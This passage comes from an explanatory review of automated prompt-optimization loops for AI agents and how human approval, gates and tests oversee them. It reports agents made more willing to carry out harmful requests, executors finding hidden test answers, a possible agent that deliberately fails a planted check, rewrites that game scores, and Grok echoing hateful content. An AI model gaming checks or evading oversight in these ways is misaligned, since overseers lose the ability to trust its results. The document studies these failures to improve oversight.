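Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that steady improvement requires both, but the evidence is thin. With only 30 test cases, the best prompt's gain amounts to two more correct answers, and the standard error of such a score is about 8 points. The loop also seems to have used the same 30 cases to choose its prompts.

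In a much larger test on live traffic, LinkedIn randomly assigned users for two weeks either to the old agent, which had a handwritten prompt, or to the new system. The new system resolved 42.7% of product questions without a human, compared with 33.7% for the old agent, across about 89,000 conversations. It completed 66.6% of cancellations without a human, compared with 61.9%. On 356 labelled routing decisions for each system, the new system chose the correct team 68.8% of the time, compared with 38.2%. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Customer satisfaction and thumbs-down ratings did not get worse, as they might have if the new system had improved the first two figures by making it harder to reach a human.

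It is unclear how much of this came from the rewritten prompts, because the new system also let the agent decide when to search the help articles and added continuous evaluation. Wang, Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested all the changes together. In the 30-case simulation the best prompt gained less than seven points, so a good part of the 31-point gain in routing may have come from the other changes, although the two tasks differ.

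People affect the system mainly through the rules and the score. Three reviewers labelled 100 support chats, and the automatic evaluation agreed with their labels 87% of the time when it graded several qualities separately, but only 67% when it gave a single overall grade. After automatic regression checks, a new prompt reaches users in stages, and the system can return to the previous version if a safeguard fails. Wang, Tu and colleagues don't mention anyone reading the prompt before it goes live, though someone may. They also don't report how many prompts have gone live or how many LinkedIn has withdrawn.

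### OpenAI's guide to self-evolving agents

*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a guide OpenAI published for developers, describes a loop for drafting regulatory documents. The guide's simplified agent summarises sections of a drug application. Four graders score each summary: one looks for the exact chemical names, one checks that the length is near 100 words, one measures similarity to the source text, and a judge model rates the overall quality. A summary passes if three graders pass it or if the average score is at least 0.85. If it fails, an optimizer writes a new prompt and the agent tries the section again, up to three times.

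The example run covers five sections and produces five rewrites. On the first section, the seed prompt's summary averaged 0.805 and failed. The second rewrite's summary averaged 0.762 but passed because three graders passed it, so the loop kept a prompt with a lower average than the one it replaced.

The final prompt is supposed to produce summaries, but it contains the instruction "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret" and requires every detail of the source in the original order. The likely causes are that the optimizer's fixed instructions forbid losing or paraphrasing anything and that two of the graders reward staying close to the source. Anyone who read this prompt would probably question it, but the loop accepted it, and its last two summaries passed with average scores of 0.737 and 0.750.

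The selection code has faults too. When all three attempts fail, the loop writes another prompt and uses it for the next section without testing it. At the end, the code restores the most recent prompt that passed and only prints the number of the highest-scoring one, although the guide's text says that this step restores the prompt with the highest total score. In the example run, the two were the same prompt.

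For continued use, Kwatra and colleagues sketch a scheduler that checks for new documents every 24 hours and starts the loop if it finds any. The code has no human approval step, so rewritten prompts take effect automatically unless a team adds one. Kwatra and colleagues advise that real applications have more safeguards and a human who approves new prompts.

### Databricks: approval left to the user

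Databricks includes GEPA in its version of MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. According to Databricks' *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)*, the user starts a search by supplying a prompt, a set of examples and one or more scorers. A scorer can be a judge model that grades correctness or safety. The sample search for accuracy uses only the correctness scorer, and the one for safety uses only the safety scorer. Someone who copied the accuracy sample would run a search that doesn't measure safety. Several of the agents in an earlier section became more willing to carry out harmful requests under that condition.

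Databricks suggests cutting the data to 20 examples if a search takes too long. A score based on so few examples is unreliable, as Hu and Tang showed in experiments with 16 validation tasks.

MLflow automatically saves the winning prompt as a new version in a registry, a central store of prompts. The MLflow page describes no approval step, and whether there is one depends on how the user's application picks its prompt. The sample code loads the latest version, so an application that did the same in live use would switch to the new prompt as soon as the search saved it. An application that loads a specific version number would keep the old prompt until somebody changed the number.

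### Microsoft: a developer reviews the winner

In June 2026, Microsoft announced an agent optimizer as part of Foundry, its service for building and running agents. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* (2026) gives the example of an agent that approves business trips. The agent let through a $4,800 trip without a vice-president's approval because it never checked the budget. After a developer added a rule about costs, the agent began to escalate emergency trips that it had previously handled well. The optimizer searches for a prompt that fixes the first fault without causing the second. It can also change the agent's tool descriptions, its skills and the model it uses.

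A developer starts the search. An optimizer model reads records of failed runs and proposes changes, and the program scores every candidate on the same tasks. The developer then reviews what changed and why, and approves the top-scoring candidate or rejects it and searches again. Microsoft's reason for this step is that its engineers had seen rewrites that passed the evaluation but made the agent worse on requests outside the test set. The next section considers whether a person reading the rewrite would notice such a fault.

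The developer also chooses how candidates are scored, but doesn't always write the criteria. One command generates both the test tasks and the grading criteria from a one-paragraph description of the agent. If the developer accepts them unread, models have written the tasks, the criteria and the new prompt, and a person looks closely at the work only at the final approval. A setup error can also ruin the score. According to Microsoft's instructions for new users, every candidate scores zero, with no error message, if the judge model is missing.

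Microsoft lists a step for reviewing the results, then separate commands for applying a candidate and releasing it. This makes approval the default, but a team could script the commands and skip the review. Release replaces the old version for all users at once, though Microsoft is working on a way to try a candidate on part of the traffic first. While the optimizer was in limited preview, Microsoft advised against using it for production workloads.

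Agents that use tools can do damage even during a search, because an agent being tested on booking trips may book a real one. QCon AI's *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026), the summary of a forthcoming talk by Victor Dibia of Microsoft Research, recommends human review, gradual release, and test environments in which actions have no outside effects.

### AWS: approval as a rule and as a technical block

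AWS released a preview of similar tools in April 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026) states, "Every recommendation requires your approval before it ships." Developers select records of the agent's past conversations and the evaluator whose score they want to raise. According to AWS's *Recommendations*, the service then finds patterns in the failures and writes a new system prompt or new tool descriptions. If the old prompt came from a stored configuration, the service saves the new one as a separate version.

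Each recommendation is a single rewrite, and it becomes part of a loop only when the developer tests it and asks for another. The developer can test the new prompt on a fixed set of cases and then on live traffic, with some users getting the old version and others the new one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026) announced in June that these functions had left preview. In the live test, the new prompt handles real requests before the developer decides whether to adopt it for everyone, so a review that waits for the test results comes too late to protect the users who were given the new version.

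AWS's *Introducing the agent performance loop* describes the preview as "developer-triggered by design". AWS plans to let a falling score start the rewriting and testing automatically, with the result going into a review queue. The developer would still decide what to release but no longer when to look for a change. AWS also warned in *AgentCore optimization* that calls to the new functions did not appear in CloudTrail, its audit log, during the preview, so records of who did what were incomplete. It promised to add these calls.

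AWS has also published general advice for both handwritten and generated prompts. *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* recommends moving each prompt through four stages (draft, review, active and archived) and giving it a named owner, a stated purpose and evaluation criteria. It also recommends that the release software block any prompt that lacks approval or misses its minimum scores, so that the rule doesn't depend on people remembering it. This is stricter than Microsoft's sequence of commands, but customers have to set it up themselves. The guidance calls for peer review but doesn't specify what the reviewer should look for.

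Neither Microsoft's account of its optimizer nor AWS's announcements include figures on how often developers reject a rewrite or how long they spend reading one.

### Learning during use

Apart from the live tests, these tools normally don't use a rewrite on real requests until it is released. Some agents instead learn while they work. The agent handles a request, a model draws a lesson from the result, and the lesson goes into the prompt for the next request.

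The furniture shop's loop tested its blunt rule about parcels and drivers on five emails and discarded it. If the shop's agent instead learned during use, the rule would take effect immediately, and the next email from a customer wanting to return a wrongly delivered lamp would go to the wrong folder.

It is also harder to tell whether such a change helped. If each task occurs only once, the shop can't try both the old and new prompts on it, and can only compare results from before and after the change. Detecting a five-point gain that way can take more than a thousand emails from each period, and by then the prompt would have changed many more times.

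*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduced ACE, a method that can improve a system prompt before release or build up an agent's memory during use. A model that repeatedly rewrites long notes can lose details each time, so ACE makes small, structured updates that preserve the earlier material. It can also learn from the results of the agent's actions, without reference answers. The paper reports average gains over strong alternatives of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance tasks. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, an agent with ACE and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 matched a leading commercial agent that used GPT-4.1.

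Those gains may depend on the tasks being similar. Yusen Hu examined this in a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), in which the agent sees each task only once. On AppWorld, where the same apps recur, lessons from earlier tasks are often useful later. ACE did not consistently improve on agents that didn't learn when tested on Toolathlon, which is harder and has more varied tasks.

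Yusen Hu also tried to make the optimizer itself learn by giving it a memory that lasted across tasks. Hu tested two versions, one of which first practised on tasks it could retry, but neither reliably beat ordinary ACE. With a smaller model, the version with memory wrote much longer notes and did worse, possibly because nothing removed useless notes.

The thesis includes an audit of 74 Toolathlon tasks that Hu selected because agents often failed them, so its figures don't describe Toolathlon as a whole. An automated procedure compared the records of the agents' attempts with the benchmark's internal files. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, but evidence of a fault in the agent's behaviour in only 35. In the other 39, an optimizer that learned during use and assumed the agent was at fault would have looked for a mistake that the audit could not confirm, and any lesson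 it wrote would have applied to the next task immediately.

### Who makes each decision?

The table compares the five systems on the decisions a person could make. "Not stated" means the company's description doesn't cover the point.

| System | Seed prompt | Score | Limits on edits | Each candidate | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | A model writes the first prompts from business rules | LinkedIn's evaluators, which it checks against human labels | Business rules; who writes them is not stated | Program | Automatic checks and gradual rollout; human approval not stated |
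| OpenAI's guide | Developer | Developer designs four graders | Fixed instructions to the optimizer | Program | Program in the code; the text recommends a person |
| Databricks' MLflow | User | User chooses the scorers | Not stated | Program | Depends on how the application loads prompts; approval not stated |
| Microsoft Foundry | Developer's existing agent | Developer, who can have a model generate it | Developer can change the search settings | Program ranks them, developer reviews | Developer |
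| AWS AgentCore | Developer's existing prompt | Developer chooses the evaluator | Developer chooses between the prompt and the tool descriptions | Developer | Developer |

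## What does human approval of each change catch and miss?

Human reviewers are best at catching faults that someone who knows the business can see in the prompt's text, such as a missing rule or an instruction that contradicts the prompt's purpose. They often miss faults that appear only when the model runs, and they probably catch less when they have many changes to approve. Most of the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as approving a coding agent's commands, because few researchers have tested people on rewritten prompts.

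### What is approval for?

A company might want a person to approve changes in order to stop harmful edits, apply knowledge that the score doesn't reflect, or make someone answerable for the result.

A reviewer can stop a harmful edit only if they recognise that it is harmful. Microsoft relies on reviewers to catch faults that the tests miss, and a reviewer may do so if they think of requests the tests don't cover. In Microsoft's travel agent example, someone who books emergency trips would probably question a rule that escalates every expensive trip.

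A reviewer may also know something that isn't in the past data. Suppose the furniture shop is about to start repairing damaged chairs instead of taking them back. The loop learns from old emails, so it will keep sending complaints about cracked legs to Returns. The owner can correct the prompt before release. Relabelling the old emails would take longer, but every later search would then use the corrected labels.

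Human approval makes someone answerable for a change even if the review finds no fault, because customers and managers can ask the named approver about it. But holding approvers answerable is fair only if they had time to read the prompt and the authority to reject it. The law also requires some approvals, which a later section covers.

### How much reading does approval take?

Suppose a company has 20 prompts and runs a search for each one every week. Each search produces 40 candidates and keeps 20 of them, close to the numbers in the DSPy run on facilities emails. A reviewer takes 5 minutes to compare a candidate with its parent. Reviewing a release takes 30 minutes, because the reviewer compares it with the prompt now in use and looks at some outputs.

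| What the reviewer approves | Reviews per search | Time per search | Time per week, 20 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 40 | 3 h 20 min | 66 h 40 min |
| Every rewrite the loop keeps | 20 | 1 h 40 min | 33 h 20 min |
| Only the release | 1 | 30 min | 10 h |

Approving every candidate would take more than one and a half full-time jobs, and half of that time would go on rewrites that the loop discards anyway. It would also slow the loop down, since the DSPy search took less than an hour.

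Reading candidate prompts before release does little to protect users, but it can stop later versions from inheriting a mistake, such as ReAPO's instruction to return insurance answers as plain text. If an agent learns during use, reviewers can't approve only releases, because each rewrite the agent keeps takes effect immediately.

### How often do people accept a machine's mistakes?

The *Promptimizer* study of comment filters is the most direct test of people reviewing prompts, but it measured the quality of the filters, not how many harmful rewrites people caught. Evidence on how many they catch comes from other kinds of work.

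The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the problem but did not prevent it.

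Other studies found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists changed their judgment to match the AI's advice in only 67 of 560 assessments. In 38 of those 67, or 7% of all assessments, they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The 7% isn't comparable with the mammogram results, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A prompt reviewer with that habit would turn down useful rewrites.

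Participants in these medical and military experiments could form their own opinion of the case, but a prompt reviewer often can't, because the prompt's text doesn't show how the executor will respond. The reviewer may therefore lean on the validation score. In an experiment cited in the safety report, 2,784 people were also less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. Rejecting the top-scoring candidate in Microsoft's optimizer takes more work than accepting it, because it means another search.

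### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide the best figures on repeated approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were unsafe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

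Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic was promoting that check as a replacement for manual approval. The testers also had less reason to be careful than real users, because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

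Users behave differently when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. A prompt awaiting release resembles a plan more than a command, since it is longer, comes up less often and is written in ordinary language. The evidence of fatigue is therefore mostly a reason not to ask people to approve every candidate. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the 39% doesn't show that they would catch a harmful one.

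People also avoid approval requests that tell them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a user might approve a routine-looking script that can contain any code. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. A reviewer who sees only a prompt's new wording also can't see how it will affect the model's outputs.

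Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could make more review less safe. An automatic guard scores a coding agent's actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action at review number ℓ is:

$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ \ell-C)\big)$$

*C* is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the person catches everything up to the 25th review, 70% at the 40th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. When the person reviewed all 125 actions in a deliberately difficult set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending the person only 64% of the actions reduced that to 42%, because the person was less tired. These results depend on an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. If the curve is roughly right, someone who has just read 40 candidates is too tired to judge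 the release well.

Research on how well people review code changes written by AI would be closer still to prompt review. In a related study, *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) estimate from 45 real coding-agent sessions that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). This shows how often checking was absent, but not how well people check.

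### Prompt edits that changed public systems

Three incidents show that a few lines in a prompt can change how a public system behaves. People made these edits, so the incidents are evidence about reviewing and releasing prompts, not about how selection loops behave.

Requiring human approval for each prompt change achieves little if the release software accepts unapproved prompts. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to its answers to unrelated questions on X. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone bypassed the company's review process at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 and changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review,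 and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an employee's unapproved edit for an incident that February.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update on July 7 had restored old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI found the lines responsible through ablation (removing parts of the prompt to see what changes). One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human, and keep things engaging.

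A reviewer might well have objected to the line about giving offence. The advice on tone looks harmless, but xAI found that it led Grok to echo hateful posts. The instructions also returned through a code update, so requiring approval only for edits to the prompt file might have missed them. To catch such a change, the reviewer has to see the complete prompt the model receives, wherever its parts are stored.

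The third incident involved an edit that had been tested for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on April 16, 2026, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's evaluations before release showed no decline. While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed that the new line had lowered scores by 3% for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

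Anthropic doesn't mention whether anyone reviewed the wording, but a reviewer would have had little reason to object to it. Human review did miss a separate bug in the same product, which made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. The change that caused it passed several human and automated code reviews as well as the tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The company has since made prompt changes easier to review, and has also added broader evaluations and gradual release.

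### What if nobody chooses which prompts survive?

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that evolved without a person choosing the survivors. Each run had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. For 25 rounds, the agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a variation on that of one of the five most profitable agents.

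In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent with accuracy *p* made an average profit of 100 − 500(1 − *p*) per round and needed 80% accuracy to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but each output token cost one unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. The model that varied the prompts had no information about either rule.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors were heavily penalized. Where tokens were heavily penalized, it fell from 37% to 10%, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. The model needed to write out its working to get the sums right, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Accuracy did not fall in a third set of runs, where the program replaced agents at random, so the rewording did not cause the drop.

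The surviving prompts in the token market included phrases such as "Silence is mandatory" and "no reasoning, no steps shown". A reviewer reading these prompts could see that the agents no longer showed their working, but not that nine in ten answers were wrong. Measuring accuracy would have revealed this at once. The experiment therefore supports checking what the selection rewards at least as strongly as it supports reading each surviving prompt.

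*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws on evolutionary theory to distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. A company that runs a prompt-rewriting loop is a breeder. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because people judge complex AI systems by their outputs, and tests of outputs can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a prompt that causes a serious error on one request in 1,000 has a 74% chance of causing none on 300 validation tasks.

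*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also suggests that selection for intelligence could make AI systems harder to control, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that left people in control. That concern is about systems much more autonomous than a loop whose executor has fixed weights and whose prompts can't copy themselves.

Boudry and Friederich took a more optimistic view in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a response to an earlier evolutionary argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They argued that human selection of AI resembles domestication, because people choose traits they want, such as obedience. They agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without supervision could be very dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that the danger depends on what the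 selection favours and who controls reproduction, and notes that Müller and colleagues draw a similar distinction. On this view, people can stay in control by setting the criteria, without approving each survivor. But the token market shows that a simple, deliberate criterion can still produce something its designers would not want from a working product.

### When should a person approve a prompt?

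The best argument for approving every release is that a reader can consider requests that the tests don't include. A rule that promises refunds to customers with closed accounts might never apply to a validation task, but anyone reading the prompt could see it. This partly answers the concern of Müller and colleagues about judging systems only by their outputs. A release can affect every user at once, and reviewing it takes far less time than reviewing all the candidates. However, a careful reader can still approve something like Anthropic's length limit, and a known fault stays in use while its correction waits for a reviewer.

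Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, treat human approval as one more step that can fail. They write about agents' actions, but their objections apply to prompts too. A large group of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review. A violation may also happen before the request reaches anyone, or result from a series of steps that each look innocent. The next section covers the equivalent problem with prompt edits. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that an organisation should first decide when to ask a person, what information to show, and what the approval permits.

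*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes one way to make that decision. The program blocks actions that break fixed rules, allows those that a second set of rules marks as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. For the furniture shop, it could block any prompt that drops a folder, accept a rewording that leaves nearly all test emails in the same folders, and ask the owner about new rules. The owner would see each new rule next to the emails it moves to another folder, which is much more informative than the wording alone.

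Low-risk changes are hard to recognise because harmless-looking text can have large effects. Counting how many outputs change is safer than judging the wording, but it covers only the emails in the test. There is also little evidence for selective approval. Kaptein and colleagues offer a conceptual framework without experiments, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) lists a similar division by risk as an idea for future studies to test.

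Others think people should set the goal and the limits and let the loop choose the prompts, as LinkedIn appears to do. A loop can use a well-designed score to measure a prompt's effects on hundreds of cases, while a person reading the prompt gets tired and has to guess at them. Choosing rewrites by reading alone worked poorly in Zhou and Cheng's test, though a model did the reading and people might do better. Correcting the score also improves every later search, whereas rejecting a prompt affects only that prompt.

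This arrangement depends on people anticipating what could go wrong. A limit that protected required clauses would have saved the tax rules in Wahi's contract-review prompt, but someone would have had to write that limit before the optimizer deleted the rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of agent permission systems in which Michael and Roesner found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. A support prompt has the same problem when the company's products or policies change, because until someone updates the score, it keeps rewarding answers that are now wrong.

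## What can replace approval of each change?

Automatic controls can replace much of the case-by-case approval. Fixed limits protect text that the loop shouldn't touch, tests block changes that lower measured quality, and gradual release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. The most detailed trial of these controls is a simulation without a language model. Its gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and an audit found none of the 144 harmful. Gates tested on real language models also block most bad changes, but they work less well against damage that builds up over many small changes. People still have to choose the tests and the limits.

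### Limits on edits and separate roles

A fixed limit on edits can protect required text, such as the tax rules that Wahi's optimizer deleted. LinkedIn's business rules serve a similar purpose. The next section covers the legal use of limits that a company fixes in advance.

In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) proposes a broad limit for lenders, under which the system may change its instructions, its tool logic and how its components fit together, but never the model's weights. Every change is then a difference between two texts, which a supervisor can review. The lender gives up any improvement that can't be made through instructions and components.

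Limits on the size of an edit slow down memorisation. Wahi allows one new worked example per round, because copying a test case into the prompt is the quickest way to overfit. The example has to use invented names and include the principle it illustrates.

Separating roles addresses a different risk, that an optimizer will approve and apply its own bad edit. In Wahi's system, one model diagnoses failures but may not write prompt text, and the optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small edit. A judge model, called the Teacher, then grades the wording. None of the three can open files, run tests or change the prompt. A coordinating agent does these things, but may apply only edits that have passed the checks.

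### Checks that overrule the judge

A judge model may approve a bad edit because the wording is persuasive. Wahi's system therefore runs mechanical checks before the Teacher sees the edit, and the Teacher can't reverse a rejection. These checks reject an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions (five in an agreed restructuring), tells the executor to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. If the Teacher also approves the edit, the coordinating agent applies it, reruns the training cases, and restores the old prompt if the pass rate fell.

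Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 rounds:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the executor to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many worked examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the scoring guide | 1 |
| Executor passed an impossible test case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. The problem was not apparent from reading the edits and showed up only when they were run.

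The evidence for the mechanical checks is weaker than the total suggests. The optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per round while the check allowed one, so the two rejections for too many examples mostly show that the rules conflicted. The placeholder comes from the early incident that, by Wahi's account, a person discovered in an audit. That leaves the three edits about files and commands as evidence. Wahi also does not report how many harmful edits passed every control.

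The checks add almost no compute. In one run with 100 cases, diagnosing, writing and grading the edit took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases took about 45 million. But a check catches only what its author thought of, so an instruction to open a file can get through if it uses unfamiliar wording. The optimizer can also revise a rejected edit up to three times using the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the Teacher without improving the prompt.

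### Hidden tests and impossible cases

To detect overfitting, Wahi's system hides some test cases from the optimizer at the start, and the coordinating agent reads only their overall pass rate. In the run with 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two more correct answers, though Wahi considers the result good evidence of a general improvement. Most of the other hidden sets had four to eight cases, too few to reveal much beyond a severe failure.

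Hidden cases don't help if the executor can find the answers, as happened in some of Wahi's early runs. One faulty test case had a reference answer that treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. The problem came to light because the agents gave that answer, which no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent that deliberately failed this case would escape detection.

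### Akhtyamov's admission rule

A gate that checks only the targeted error can accept a change that causes a worse error. Akhtyamov's rule therefore accepts a change only if it significantly reduces the targeted error and leaves nearly all previously correct answers correct. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar gate for loops that revise skills.

Let *n* be the number of past cases in which the targeted error could occur. The new version corrects the error in *b* of them and introduces it in *c*. The estimated improvement is *g* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the first condition requires the lower end of its 95% confidence interval to be above zero:

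$$g-1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n^2}-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n^3}}>0$$

For the second condition, let *C* be the set of past cases that the current version gets right:

$$\frac{\text{number of cases in } C \text{ that the new version gets wrong}}{\text{number of cases in } C}\le 0.005$$

Akhtyamov tested the rule on a simulated lender that screens the owners of its customers. The system flags a customer if an owner has both a large enough stake and a worrying record, such as an official designation or bad press. Partway through, the supervisor changes how to calculate the stake. Suppose a holding company owns 40% of the customer and a designated person owns half of the holding company. The old calculation uses the 40%, while the new one multiplies the stakes along the chain and gets 20%, which is below the 25% threshold. After the change, a system that still uses the old calculation raises many false alarms.

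One proposed edit was to stop treating official designations as a reason to flag anyone. Among 4,561 past cases that the system should clear, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4. The net improvement of 6.2 percentage points, with a lower limit of 5.5, met the first condition. But the edit also caused wrong answers in 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 cases that the old version had answered correctly, mostly by clearing designated owners with large stakes. The gate allows at most 0.5%, or 33 cases, so it rejected the edit.

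The loop later tried replacing the whole ownership check with one that multiplies the stakes. The change passed the gate, lowering the false-alarm rate by 26.3 points and breaking 21 correct cases (0.3%).

### What did the simulation find?

Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times, with three kinds of rule change at three levels of severity. For comparison, a loop without the gate accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in the latest 500 cases. A third version had the gate but kept the old labels on past cases.

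| Version | Changes proposed | Admitted | Found harmful | Runs with over 10% missed flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, updated labels | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Gate, outdated labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| No gate | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |

The loop without the gate did so badly because analysts reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they found nearly every false alarm while most missed flags went undetected. Flagging fewer people therefore looked like an improvement. In one group of runs, the false-alarm rate fell to 2.0%, the same as with the correct rule, while the system missed an average of 79.7% of the customers it should have flagged. The ungated loop did well only when the supervisor raised the ownership threshold, because flagging fewer people was then the right response.

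Outdated labels made the gate reject every correct change. Suppose the ownership threshold for flagging a customer rises from 25% to 40%. A customer whose owner holds 30% should now pass, but the old label is "flag", so a version that follows the new rule appears to make an error. The gate tested the exactly correct version 470 times and rejected it every time. Akhtyamov's solution is to apply the new rule to the stored facts of past cases to produce new labels. A person still has to write that rule, and if it contains a mistake, the gate will favour changes that reproduce the mistake.

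A fixed rule with random errors stood in for the agent, and a program picked edits from a list that included the right answer, so no language model was involved. A language model writing free text could propose edits with much wider side effects.

The audit that produced the zero is also weak, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The gate used the even-numbered past cases and the audit used the odd-numbered ones. The same rule labelled both halves, so a change that passed on one would almost always pass on the other. The results on later cases are more informative. In eight of the nine conditions, the gated system ended with the same error rates as a system that had the correct rule from the start.

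In the ninth condition, the gate blocked the correct change in half of the runs because random errors looked like damage. Suppose a correct change fixes the answer in 21% of cases, and chance reverses the outcome in the same 2% of cases under both versions. In 2% of that 21%, chance makes the old answer right and the new one wrong. That is 0.42% of all cases, or about 0.54% of those the old version got right, which is just over the limit. With a limit of 1%, all ten runs recovered. No harmful change got through at either setting, so the experiment doesn't show what harm the stricter limit would prevent.

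### How much evidence should a change need?

Gates for real language models can accept changes that scored well by luck, as described earlier, because they test many changes on the same cases. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this with small Qwen models that revised their prompts when there was no real improvement to find. A loop that kept any higher-scoring prompt accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help on fresh problems. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

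ZayxShawn's gate treats each comparison as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and counts only tasks on which the two prompts disagree. If the new prompt is right, the gate multiplies the stake by 1.5, and if the old one is right, it halves the stake. It accepts the new prompt as soon as the stake reaches 20. A prompt that is no better has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however often the program checks. Eight wins in a row are enough, but with one loss, the new prompt needs ten wins. In the furniture shop, nine corrected emails and three spoiled ones would leave a stake of 4.8, so the shop would normally keep its old prompt.

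That guarantee applies to each decision, so a run that tests 100 useless prompts could still accept about five. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, introduced TRUST, a gate with an error budget for the whole run. Each test uses up part of the budget, and a language model can assign more of it to promising changes. The aim is to keep the following rate below a chosen limit:

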